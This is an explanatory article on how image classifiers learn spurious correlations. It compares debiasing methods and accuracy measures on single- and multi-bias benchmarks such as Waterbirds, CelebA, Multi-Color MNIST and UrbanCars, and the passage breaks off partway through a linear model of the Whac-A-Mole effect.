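# Real photographs and synthetic images in multi-bias benchmarks for debiased training

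## Spurious correlations, debiased training and datasets with several biases

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as waterbird or landbird. It learns from labelled examples, in which some properties often occur with a class but do not define it. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, and in collections of celebrity portraits, people with blond hair are mostly women. A classifier that relies on such a property does well until a picture breaks the pattern. Researchers call this association a spurious correlation, and methods meant to keep a classifier from relying on it are called debiased training.

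Researchers compare these methods on benchmarks, which are datasets with a known bias and an agreed way of scoring. Most early benchmarks contained one bias. Several newer ones contain two or more, since real-world photographs seldom have only one misleading property. Some of the newer benchmarks use coloured digits or pictures that a program has assembled or generated, and others use real photographs of faces. It is unclear whether a good score on one kind predicts a good score on the other.

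*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect among the names that separate research communities give to much the same failure. The last is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was following cues unrelated to the sums. "Bias" can mean either uneven accuracy across groups or predictions that depend on an attribute, and *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) found persistent confusion between the two in a review of 415 papers. Debiased training targets the dependence on an attribute, but its usual test measures uneven accuracy across groups.

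### How ordinary training arrives at a shortcut

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset that illustrates the mechanism well. The *target*, the property the classifier is meant to predict, is the type of bird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land, with the backgrounds swapped for the rest. The background is therefore a *bias attribute*, a property other than the target that correlates with the target in the training data. A *bias label* is an annotation of a picture's value for this attribute. A picture is *bias-guiding* if its background agrees with the correlation and *bias-conflicting* if it does not, as with a duck in a bamboo forest.

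The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss over the $n$ training pictures as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a training picture, $y_i$ is its correct label, and the loss $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the model gives that label less probability. Every picture counts equally. The rule "water means waterbird" already gives the right answer for 95% of them, and about 240 exceptions remain in a training set of 4,795. A large network can simply memorize those. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, argue that this is what tends to happen. Among all the ways for a large network to fit its training data perfectly, training favours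 those that leave fewer examples to memorize. If the shape of a bird is a noisier signal than the colour of its background, then the background rule plus a few hundred memorized exceptions is the cheaper solution. Such a rule, which relies on a bias attribute in place of the target's own features, is a *shortcut*.

Memorizing exceptions does not help a model classify new pictures. In the original Waterbirds experiments, a ResNet50, a common image network, was trained with ERM and classified every training picture correctly. Its accuracy on test pictures was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% in its worst group.

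A bias attribute that correlates with the target harms a model only when it is easier to learn than the target. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Learning from Failure* with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which nearly all the 7s, for example, have the same colour. With the digit as the target and colour as the bias attribute, accuracy on a test set without the correlation was 50.3%, against 96.4% for a model trained on unbiased data. With colour as the target and the digit as the bias attribute, accuracy was 99.97%, practically the same as without any bias. The model also learns the easier bias attribute early in training. The loss on guiding pictures fell quickly to nearly zero, while the loss on conflicting pictures rose at first. Several of the debiasing methods below depend on that difference in timing.

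More data from the same distribution would not necessarily help. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* that a model can minimize the expected loss over the whole training distribution, and be nearly perfect on it, but still fail when the correlation between class and attribute changes.

### Two biases, four groups

Suppose the bird pictures have a second bias, a copyright tag in the corner. (Delzer and Bender mention a classifier that recognized horses by such a tag.) Let 95% of the waterbirds carry the tag and 95% of the landbirds lack it. Each picture can then agree or disagree with each of the two correlations, which gives four groups. *Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) labels them GG, GC, CG and CC, with one letter per bias, G for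 guiding or C for conflicting. A waterbird on water without a tag belongs to GC, and a waterbird on land without a tag to CC.

If the two attributes are independent within each class, each group's share is the product of its two attribute frequencies. GG contains 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the pictures, GC and CG contain 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% each, and CC contains 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Each additional bias multiplies the share of the all-conflicting group by 0.05.

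| Biases | Groups | Guiding for every bias | Conflicting for every bias | All-conflicting pictures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 5% | 5,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 90.25% | 0.25% | 250 |
| 3 | 8 | 85.74% | 0.0125% | 12.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 81.45% | 0.000625% | 0.6 |

A training set as small as Waterbirds would contain about twelve CC pictures under two biases and, on average, fewer than one under three. These counts assume that the biases are independent. If the exceptions to one correlation were always exceptions to the other, CC would hold the full 5%, and if they never coincided, it would be empty. The designer of an artificial dataset can choose how often they coincide, but collectors of photographs have to accept the proportions they find or discard pictures until the proportions are right.

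The CC group is small, and it is the only one in which both shortcuts give the wrong answer. A GC picture penalizes reliance on the tag but still rewards reliance on the background. Repeating the few CC pictures is a poor substitute for training on more varied ones, because a network that sees the same few pictures often enough memorizes them. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) showed the importance of variety by training on Colored MNIST in batches of 256. When conflicting pictures made up half of each batch but came from a pool in which only 1% of the data conflicted, accuracy on unbiased test images was 67.2%. When each batch held about two conflicting pictures from a more varied pool, with 5% conflicting, accuracy was 78.0%.

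Papers define groups differently, which affects comparisons between them. The Waterbirds paper forms a group from each combination of class and attribute, so waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are separate groups. With two classes and two binary biases, this gives eight groups. Kim and colleagues pool the classes, which gives four. The worst group under one scheme need not correspond to the worst group under the other.

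### What an accuracy figure averages over

A model's performance across several groups can be summarized in different ways, which can give very different results. Let $A_g$ be the accuracy in group $g$ and $p_g$ that group's share of the training data.

*In-distribution accuracy* is the weighted average $\sum_g p_g A_g$. It estimates performance on new pictures with the same correlations as the training set. *Unbiased accuracy* is the plain average of the $A_g$, in which a group of 250 pictures counts as much as a group of 90,000. *Worst-group accuracy* is the smallest $A_g$.

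Take an invented bird classifier that scores 98% on GG, 80% on GC, 70% on CG and 30% on CC. Its in-distribution accuracy is

0.9025 × 98 + 0.0475 × 80 + 0.0475 × 70 + 0.0025 × 30 = 95.6%.

Its unbiased accuracy is (98 + 80 + 70 + 30) / 4 = 69.5%, and its worst-group accuracy is 30%. If its accuracy on CC fell from 30% to zero, its in-distribution accuracy would drop by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A model with 90% accuracy in every group would have lower in-distribution accuracy than this one but much higher unbiased and worst-group accuracy. The invented model does worse on CG than on GC, so it seems to rely more on the background than on the tag.

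Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced the weighting by training shares to correct for the makeup of their Waterbirds test set. They had given the test set equal numbers of each bird on each background so that they could measure accuracy on the rare groups reliably. This removed the correlation between bird and background, so a plain average over the test set would not have reflected accuracy on data with that correlation. They therefore computed accuracy for each group and weighted the results by the groups' proportions in the skewed training set.

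A low score in a conflicting group suggests a shortcut but does not prove one. "Bias" can mean uneven accuracy across groups or dependence on the spurious attribute, and unbiased and worst-group accuracy measure only the first. It is safe to infer the second from the first only if the groups are otherwise alike. In real data, as Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues point out, one group may contain more wrong labels than another. They therefore built a synthetic dataset whose groups differ only in the class and the spurious attribute.

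### The methods that recur

Most comparisons include much the same methods. Six of them need bias labels for training, and the simplest three are upweighting, upsampling and GroupDRO. If $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$ and $p_g$ is the group's share of the training data, ERM minimizes $\sum_g p_g L_g$, so large groups dominate. *Upweighting* multiplies each picture's loss by $1/p_g$, which changes the objective to $\sum_g L_g$ and makes every group count the same. *Upsampling* does this by drawing pictures from small groups more often. *GroupDRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimization, minimizes $\max_g L_g$, the loss of the group that is currently worst. In practice, it keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high loss. ERM's objective corresponds to in-distribution accuracy, upweighting's to unbiased accuracy and GroupDRO's to worst-group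 accuracy.

But the mirroring holds only for training loss. Once a network fits every training picture, the loss is close to zero in every group, which leaves GroupDRO no differences to correct. On a hair-colour task with real faces, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues got 41.1% worst-group accuracy with both ERM and GroupDRO. After they added a strong penalty on large parameters, which prevents a perfect fit, GroupDRO rose to 86.7% and ERM fell to 37.8%.

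*SUBG* does the opposite of upsampling and discards pictures from the large groups until all groups are as small as the smallest. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found subsampling much more effective than upweighting for very large networks, because it removes the majority that made the shortcut easy to rely on. The loss of data rises steeply with the number of biases. In the two-bias example above, four groups of 250 would remain from 100,000 pictures, a loss of 99%. *DFR*, or deep feature reweighting, trains a network normally and then refits only its final linear layer on a small set with balanced groups. *LISA*, from Yao and colleagues, trains on blends of two pictures that share a class but differ in the bias attribute, or that share the attribute but differ in class.

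Bias labels are expensive, and nobody can supply them for a bias that nobody has noticed. Four further methods try to infer the bias from the behaviour of a model:

- *LfF* (Learning from Failure), the method of Nam and colleagues, trains two networks side by side. The loss function of one exaggerates whatever is easy to learn and so makes that network thoroughly biased, while the other gives most weight to pictures on which the biased network does badly.
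- *JTT*, which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Just Train Twice*, trains an ERM model briefly, collects the training pictures it gets wrong, repeats those many times in the training set and trains a new model on the result.
- *EIIL*, from Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, starts from an ERM model and searches for a split of the training data across which the link between that model's output and the true class varies most. On Waterbirds the split largely separates guiding from conflicting pictures. GroupDRO, or a method that looks for features with a stable link to the class, can then use the inferred groups.
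- *DebiAN*, from Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, alternates between two networks. A "discoverer" divides the pictures of each class into two sets so as to maximize the gap in the classifier's confidence between them, and the classifier then gives extra weight to the set on which it does worse.

These methods depend on labels more than they appear to. Averaged over two image tasks and two language tasks, JTT closes about three quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and GroupDRO. However, Liu and colleagues chose its settings on a validation set with group labels, and they report that those labels are essential. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, the validation data were as skewed as the training data and had so few minority examples that the choice of settings was unreliable. This problem should get worse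 with two biases, because the group that matters most is the smallest.

It can also be unclear which bias such a method has inferred. JTT puts all its errors in a single list, which does not distinguish a picture with an odd background from one with an odd tag. Li, Hoogs and Xu designed the alternation in DebiAN partly to catch different biases at different stages of training. They also made Multi-Color MNIST, a test with two biases, because earlier studies had scored methods on one bias at a time.

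### From drawn digits to photographs as collected

Benchmarks differ in where their pixels come from and, separately, in who decided how often each attribute occurs with each class. People often call a dataset "real" based only on its pixels, even though its designer may have created all of its correlations.

| Kind of image | Examples | Pixels | Frequencies of attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn or recoloured | Colored MNIST, Multi-Color MNIST | artificial | set by the designer |
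| Composited photographs | Waterbirds, UrbanCars | real parts, artificial whole | set by the designer |
| Generated images | Spawrious | artificial | set by the designer |
| Real photographs, resampled | BFFHQ, MultiCelebA | real | set by the designer |
| Real photographs, as collected | CelebA hair colour | real | as found |

The most artificial images are scanned digits coloured by a short program. Composited images look more like photographs. For Waterbirds, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues cut birds out of one existing photo collection and pasted them onto oceans, lakes, bamboo forests and broadleaf forests from another. UrbanCars applies the same method to cars, with two biases. In generated datasets such as Spawrious, a set of dog pictures, a text-to-image model produces the whole scene from a written description. The table lacks one combination, artificial pixels with frequencies that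 nobody chose. This would happen if someone asked an image generator for blond people and kept whatever mixture of men and women it produced.

Synthetic images allow more control than resampling real photographs. Yi and colleagues define a pure shift in correlation as one in which the images for a given class and attribute stay the same and only the pairing of class with attribute changes. Pasting birds onto backgrounds comes close to this, since any bird can go on any background. With photographs of faces, a designer can fix the proportions of the labelled attributes, but make-up, hairstyle and lighting depend on which people are selected.

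BFFHQ (Biased FFHQ) is a single-bias example of such selection. Kim, Lee and Choo (2021), in *BiaSwap*, first assembled it from FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, and used 19,200 pictures for training. In the version of Lee and colleagues, the target is age, with people aged 10 to 29 as "young" and those aged 40 to 59 as "old", and the bias attribute is gender. Young women and old men make up 99.5% of the training data, so a training set of 19,200 would contain 96 conflicting faces. Lee and colleagues tested only on conflicting pictures, because a fully biased classifier could get the guiding half of a balanced test set right. The same method also works for breast MRI scans. Won (2025), in *SpurBreast*, describes setting aside 150 randomly chosen patients for testing and then selecting training cases so that, for instance, ethnicity correlates with the presence of a tumour.

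The hair-colour task on CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs, needs no such selection because the correlation is already in the collection. The target is blond or dark hair, the bias attribute is gender, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. Gender also correlates with other visible attributes. When Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues withheld the gender label and gave GroupDRO the label "wearing lipstick" instead, along with four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, not far below the 86.7% with the correct label. They could not balance the test set as they had for Waterbirds, because they could not create more photographs of blond men.

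The composited bird images in Waterbirds and the collected face photographs in CelebA gave similar results in that paper. With settings tuned for each method, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for upweighting and 91.4% for GroupDRO. On CelebA it was 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%, respectively. With one bias and full labels, plain upweighting achieved between 86% and 88% of GroupDRO's gain over ERM on both datasets.

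## Controlled experiments with drawn digits and composited cars

Two artificial datasets brought two-bias tests into general use. Multi-Color MNIST (2022) has handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, and UrbanCars (2023) has cars cut out of photographs and pasted into city and country scenes. Zhiheng Li is the first author of both papers. Each dataset has preset strengths for both biases and a balanced test set, so researchers can tell from the scores which combination of biases makes a classifier fail.

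### Digits on two colours

Multi-Color MNIST adds a second colour to the design of Colored MNIST. The background has one colour on the left and another on the right, and each digit has a usual colour for each side. In the main version, the left side has the digit's usual colour in 99% of the training images and the right side in 95%. In the test set, each side has the usual colour in half of the images.

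Li, Hoogs and Xu doubted that rankings on one-bias datasets would help anyone design a method for practical use. Earlier research had found that classifiers of gender in face photographs relied on several independent attributes, including lipstick, eyebrow thickness and nose width. Li, Hoogs and Xu gave the two colours different strengths because they thought biases of unequal strength were more common in reality. The first letter of each group's name stands for the left colour. If the colours vary independently within each class, GG makes up 94.05% of the training set, GC 4.95%, CG 0.95% and CC 0.05%. CC would have about 30 of MNIST's 60,000 training digits.

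| Method | Unbiased accuracy | GG | GC (right conflicts) | CG (left conflicts) | CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.4 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 27.5 | 5.2 |
| LfF | 52.0 | 99.6 | 4.7 | 98.6 | 5.1 |
| EIIL | 69.7 | 100.0 | 97.2 | 70.8 | 10.9 |
| DebiAN | 72.0 | 100.0 | 95.6 | 76.5 | 16.0 |
| Rank regularization | 73.6 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 79.1 | 18.3 |
| VCBA | 73.1 | 100.0 | 90.9 | 77.5 | 24.1 |

The first four rows are from the original paper. ERM mostly relies on the left colour. A conflicting right colour lowers its accuracy by about three points, while a conflicting left colour lowers it by more than 70. On CC, where both colours are associated with wrong digits, ERM does worse than the 10% expected from random guessing among ten digits.

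LfF, which trains a deliberately biased second network, has the opposite weakness. It can classify images when the left colour conflicts but almost always fails when the right colour does, and its unbiased accuracy is lower than ERM's. This is an early example of what a paper the following year named the *Whac-A-Mole effect*, in which reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increases its errors from another.

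To find the cause, Li, Hoogs and Xu tested after every epoch, or pass through the training data, whether LfF's biased network could tell guiding images from conflicting ones. It was right 100% of the time for the left colour and 50% for the right colour, which is no better than chance. Park, Jung and colleagues (2022) found the same in *Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization*. LfF's biased network classified 98.8% of the digits correctly when only the right colour conflicted and 3.2% when only the left one did, so it had learned only the left-colour bias. LfF then gives extra weight to images with an unusual left colour, most of which still have the usual right colour.

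DebiAN does better here because its discoverer network tracks the classifier's current failures rather than whatever is easiest to learn. By the end of the first epoch, the discoverer could detect conflicts in either colour with 60% to 70% accuracy. Its accuracy for both colours then drifted towards 50% as the classifier relied less on them, leaving fewer failures for the discoverer to detect. Still, most of DebiAN's advantage over ERM comes from CG, and its accuracy on CC is only six points above chance.

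Later methods have not solved the CC group either. Park and colleagues trained a biased network with a penalty that makes its internal features redundant, which pushes it towards both colours at once. They then gave its mistakes extra weight when training the main model, which reached 18.3% on CC. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on the same task. Among those without unbiased training data, VCBA scored highest on CC, at 24.1%. The paper's own method, BISE, removes neurons from an ordinarily trained network and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. It scored 7.7% on CC, or 13.7% after further training, and its authors list interacting biases among its limitations. FFW, which did have unbiased data, scored 35.9% on CC, but it scored between 34% and 40% in every other group too. A model trained on unbiased coloured digits classifies nearly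 all of them correctly, so the low scores are not due to the digits being hard to recognise.

### How UrbanCars is put together

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) considered the biases in digit datasets unrealistic and wanted a test with more lifelike images. They also objected to evaluations that take several labelled attributes from a photo collection without checking that classifiers use them as shortcuts. This is easy to check on a dataset assembled from parts.

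The target in UrbanCars is the type of car, urban or country. The two bias attributes are the background and an object beside the car, and each of these is also either urban or country. The construction has five steps:

1. The cars come from Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of 196 models. Sedans and hatchbacks, for example, count as urban, and trucks and vans as country. An image segmentation program cuts each car out of its photograph, and the designers discard any cut-out in which the program detects a person.
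2. The backgrounds come from Places, a collection of scene photographs. Alleys, crosswalks and petrol stations are among the urban scenes, and the country scenes are forest, field and desert roads. The designers remove scenes that already contain people, cars or any of the objects used in the next step.
3. The objects come from LVIS, a dataset of photographs with outlined objects. Fire hydrants, stop signs, parking meters and traffic lights are urban, and cows, horses and sheep are country. Objects whose outline is in several pieces are left out, since something probably stood in front of them.
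4. A script pastes the car into the centre of the scene, in a square half as wide as the image, and the object to its right, in a square a quarter as wide.
5. The designers choose backgrounds and objects so that each matches the class of the car 95% of the time, independently of the other.

With $y$ for the type of car, $b$ for the background and $c$ for the object, the last step means

$$P(b=y \mid y) = P(c=y \mid y) = 0.95, \qquad P(b,c \mid y) = P(b \mid y)\,P(c \mid y).$$

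The training set has 4,000 urban cars and 4,000 country cars. Of these 8,000 images, 7,220 are in GG, 380 each are in GC and CG, and 20 are in CC, where the first letter refers to the background and the second to the object. The equal class sizes also avoid the class imbalance of Waterbirds, where one class makes up more than three quarters of the training images. In the validation and test sets, all eight combinations of car, background and object are equally common.

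The parts of an UrbanCars image are all real, and the car labels are somewhat untidy, like those in real data. The designers' list classes the coupé version of one Aston Martin as an urban car and the convertible as a country car.

### Why three gaps replaced the worst group

Worst-group accuracy was the usual measure on Waterbirds. Li and colleagues found it inadequate for two biases because the worst group is nearly always one in which both conflict, so the measure ignores what happens when only one does. They report in-distribution accuracy $A_{ID}$ together with three differences:

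$$\text{background gap} = A_{CG} - A_{ID}, \quad \text{object gap} = A_{GC} - A_{ID}, \quad \text{joint gap} = A_{CC} - A_{ID}.$$

A negative gap is a loss of accuracy, and zero means that the conflict does no harm.

In their experiments, for example, one version of EIIL raised accuracy on CC to 50.6%, from 28.4% with ERM, but lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 70.8% on images in which only the object conflicted. EIIL is a clear improvement when judged by its hardest group, and of these measures only the object gap reveals the new weakness.

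But a method can also have small gaps because it does badly everywhere, so the gaps are informative only alongside in-distribution accuracy. With labels for both biases, SUBG had gaps of 4.7, 0.3 and 6.3 points, but its in-distribution accuracy was 71.1%, against 97.6% for ERM. SUBG cuts all eight groups to the size of the smallest, which has ten images, so it learned from about 80 of the 8,000 training images.

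### The results of 2023

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with each method and averaged the results over six runs. The table gives their main results. The number after JTT and EIIL is how many epochs they trained the model that infers the bias.

| Method | Bias information in training | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
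| GroupDRO | both labels | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| DI | both labels | 89.0 | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| DFR | both labels | 89.7 | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |
| GroupDRO | background labels | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO | object labels | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| LfF | inferred | 97.2 | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 |
| JTT, 1 | inferred | 95.9 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, 2 | inferred | 94.6 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
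| EIIL, 1 | inferred | 95.5 | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, 2 | inferred | 95.5 | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| DebiAN | inferred | 98.0 | −14.9 | −10.5 | −69.0 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | types of bias, object outlines | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

ERM loses 15.3 points when the background conflicts with the car and 11.2 when the object does. When both conflict, it loses 69.2, far more than the sum of the two. The classifier is usually right as long as one of the cues agrees with the car, so a test with only one bias would have missed most of the drop.

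Labels for both biases help considerably. Domain-independent training (DI), which learns a separate output layer for each combination of bias values, nearly eliminated all three gaps. In-distribution accuracy fell by 8.6 points with DI and by 6.0 points with GroupDRO.

With labels for only one bias, the Whac-A-Mole effect was large. ERM, with its stopping point chosen using background labels, had a background gap of 14.6 points and an object gap of 11.3. GroupDRO with the same labels reduced the background gap to 4.2 but widened the object gap to 26.9. Object labels had the reverse effect. The effect was most extreme for SUBG, whose background gap reached 60.2 points with object labels alone, about four times ERM's. It also appeared with CutMix, a common augmentation method that pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, which tripled the background gap to 45.0 points.

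DebiAN had the best unbiased accuracy in the original Multi-Color MNIST comparison, but its results on UrbanCars are almost the same as ERM's, even though both datasets are controlled and have two known, independent biases of similar strength. LfF was more consistent, reducing its reliance on one bias and increasing its reliance on the other on both datasets, although the shift was much smaller on UrbanCars.

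Li and colleagues traced the failures of bias-inferring methods to the order in which ERM learns the biases. The car, background and object in each image are all labeled either urban or country, so the researchers could compare each prediction with all three labels. On the balanced validation set, a model that ignored the background would match the background label half the time. After one epoch, ERM's predictions matched the background label in 82.6% of images and the object label in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%.

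The bias that a method infers from ERM's early behaviour therefore depends on how long ERM has trained. After one epoch, the mistakes that JTT collects are largely images with a conflicting background. Repeating them in training halved the background gap and widened the object gap. After two epochs, more of the mistakes were images with a conflicting object, and repeating them narrowed the object gap and widened the background gap. EIIL's results changed in the same way. With the 40 to 60 epochs that JTT needs on Waterbirds, its gaps stayed close to ERM's. A version of LfF with two biased networks, each meant to catch one bias, had slightly larger gaps than ERM, at 15.6, 12.7 and 71.2 points.

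Even these methods had some help from bias labels. Li and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on the validation set to choose the stopping epoch, which requires labels for both biases. The methods might have done worse without those labels.

### Last Layer Ensemble

Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, assumes that the kinds of bias are known but not labelled in each image. It changes each kind of bias in copies of the training images. To change the background, it pastes a car and an object from one class onto a scene from the other class, after filling the holes in that scene with repeated patches of its surroundings. To change the object, it keeps the car and the scene and pastes in an object from the other class. Both operations need the car's class and the outlines of the car and the object, but no bias labels.

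Training a single classifier on all the copies can fail because a change aimed at one bias may make another more conspicuous. The method therefore trains three output layers on top of one shared network. One layer learns from the original images, one from those with a new background and one from those with a new object. A further layer, the shift classifier, estimates which of the three kinds an image belongs to. For a new image $x$, the class scores are the weighted sum

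$$z(x) = \sum_{d} P(d \mid x)\, z_d(x),$$

where $z_d(x)$ contains the scores from output layer $d$ and $P(d \mid x)$ is the shift classifier's estimate. An image that looks as if it has an unusual background thus gets its answer mainly from the layer that trained on unusual backgrounds.

The shift classifier has to recognize the biases, which could lead the shared network to represent them more strongly. To prevent this, the method blocks the shift classifier's training signal from reaching the shared network. Without the block, the joint gap grew from 5.9 to 7.7 points. When the shared network was frozen after ordinary training, so that only the output layers could change, the gap was 43.3 points.

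Last Layer Ensemble's final gaps of 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points were the best overall balance among the methods that did not use bias labels, and its in-distribution accuracy fell by less than one point. However, the comparison favours Last Layer Ensemble because its design uses advance knowledge of the biases, whereas LfF, JTT, EIIL and DebiAN have to discover them. It can also repeat the cutting and pasting that the designers used to make the dataset. The result is good evidence that a network can learn the car's own features from these images once the background and the co-occurring object stop predicting the class, but it is little evidence about photographs in which the source of bias has no outline to cut around.

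### The 2026 rerun

The designers could not distribute the UrbanCars images because they do not own the copyright to the backgrounds, so they released the code that generates the images. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) rebuilt the dataset with that code and reran several methods. The new version differs slightly from the original; for instance, 19 of the 10,000 cars replace photographs in which the segmentation program found no car. Alavi trained for 100 epochs instead of 300, averaged results over three runs and did not tune the settings for each method.

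| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.5 | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 | 20.0 |
| EIIL | 98.0 | −7.2 | −10.1 | −55.9 | 25.1 |
| JTT | 92.2 | −1.2 | −16.4 | −16.5 | 71.2 |
| GroupDRO | 95.0 | −6.8 | −4.3 | −10.7 | 80.5 |
| DFR | 94.2 | −4.8 | −3.4 | −3.6 | 86.9 |
| PEEL with exact edits | 97.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 | 94.1 |

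Worst-group accuracy here is the minimum over eight groups, which count urban and country cars separately, whereas the gaps pool the two types. ERM can therefore score 37.1% on CC as a whole but 20.0% in its worst group, because it must do far better on one type of car than on the other. Each test group contains 125 images, so the sampling error is about 2.7 points at 90% accuracy, and differences of two or three points between methods mean little.

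The Whac-A-Mole effect appeared again with JTT, which nearly closed the background gap but widened the object gap from 10.1 to 16.4 points. EIIL did not reduce one gap at the expense of the other, but it hardly improved on ERM, perhaps partly because this time nobody had used bias labels to choose its stopping point. The background harmed ERM more than the object did in 2023, but slightly less in the rerun.

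DFR improved the most. Its accuracy on CC was 44.5% in 2023, and the comparable figure for 2026 is 90.6%. The two experiments refit the last layer on balanced data from different sources. The 2023 experiment used a balanced subset of the training set, which had only about 80 images because the smallest group had ten. The network had already trained on these images and had probably memorized many of them. Alavi used the balanced validation set, which has 125 images for each of the eight combinations, all new to the network.

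This difference is probably the main cause of the improvement. ERM, which does not use the validation images for training, gained only 8.7 points on CC between the two experiments, compared with 46.1 for DFR. But nobody has changed only the source of the data, and there is some evidence that the underlying networks differed too. In 2023, refitting only the output layers of Last Layer Ensemble on edited training images gave 54.0% on CC, while a version of Alavi's method that refits only the last layer on edited training images reached 93.3%. The two methods edit the images differently, however, which could also explain some of that gap.

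The source of the data matters in practice because a balanced validation set is easy to make for UrbanCars and hard to collect elsewhere. In a collection with the same correlations as the training set, about one picture in 800 would show an urban car with both a country background and a country object, so finding 125 of them would mean searching roughly 100,000 pictures.

Alavi's method, PEEL, scored highest in the rerun when used with exact edits. PEEL starts with an ordinarily trained model and a list of candidate edits. It applies each edit to 1,000 validation images and measures how much the model's output changes. Swapping the background or the object had more than twice the effect of harmless edits such as flipping or cropping. The list also included a decoy, swapping the car itself, which changes the correct answer. This edit was rejected after a check of 50 edited images of each kind.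 PEEL then trained a new model on images with random backgrounds and objects, and a second round found no more edits to add.

The edits were exact because Alavi had stored the car, object and background of each image as separate layers. When an image generator made the edits instead, worst-group accuracy averaged 72.0% across three runs, ranging from 64.8% to 76.8%. The 94.1% is therefore best read as an estimate of what is achievable with exact edits.

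### Exact swaps and their limits

Because the layers are separate, researchers can also measure dependence on a bias directly, which an accuracy gap cannot do. They can keep the car and the object, replace the background and count how many predictions change. Alavi found that replacing the background changed 22.9% of ERM's predictions, 8.6% of GroupDRO's, 6.8% of DFR's and 1.0% of PEEL's.

For JTT the figure was 14.6%, although its background gap was just 1.2 points. The swaps suggest that JTT still uses the background, and that its gap is small because gains on some images offset losses on others. Some of the changes may instead reflect a less stable model, since JTT's in-distribution accuracy is six points lower than ERM's. Even so, a small gap does not establish that a model ignores a bias, and the gap is all that anyone can measure on most photo collections.

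This control depends on simplifications that could affect how methods rank. Hydrants and alleys occur together in real cities, but in UrbanCars the object is independent of the background once the type of car is known, so an urban car is as likely to have a hydrant beside it in a forest as in an alley. Both biases have the same strength and only two values. The car is always in the centre and the object always on its right, at fixed sizes, which may make them easier for a network to separate than in an ordinary photograph. Neither the 2023 experiments nor the rerun varied these conditions.

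The two most successful approaches that do not use bias labels, Last Layer Ensemble and PEEL with exact edits, also need a bias that someone can cut out and replace. Alavi could not run the exact version of PEEL on the CelebA hair-colour task, where the bias attribute is gender, because a photograph of a face has no separate layer for gender.

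## Why removing one bias can expose another

On UrbanCars, a classifier that had learned to ignore the background often made more mistakes when the object beside the car was unusual. Alavi explains this Whac-A-Mole effect with a linear model simple enough to work through by hand. Its classifier adds up the evidence for each class, so removing one bias can take away evidence that was offsetting another.

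### Adding up the evidence

There are two equally common classes. Every image has a *core*, which stands for the target's own features, and one or more bias attributes. Each of these features indicates either the right class or the wrong one, independently of the others. If a feature indicates the right class in a proportion $p$ of the training images, its *salience* is the log-odds

$$s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

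A feature that predicts the class correctly 90% of the time has a salience of 2.20, and one that does so 95% of the time has a salience of 2.94. A feature that is correct half the time has a salience of zero because it carries no information about the class.

Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, gives each feature a weight in proportion to its salience if it has enough data, because the log-odds of independent pieces of evidence add up. For an image whose core indicates the right class, the margin is

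$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{guiding}} s_j - \sum_{\text{conflicting}} s_j,$$

where the sums run over the bias attributes. The classifier gets the image right exactly when $M$ is positive. Removing a bias means giving the attribute a random value in every training image. The attribute then agrees with the class half the time, so its salience is zero and it drops out of the sum.

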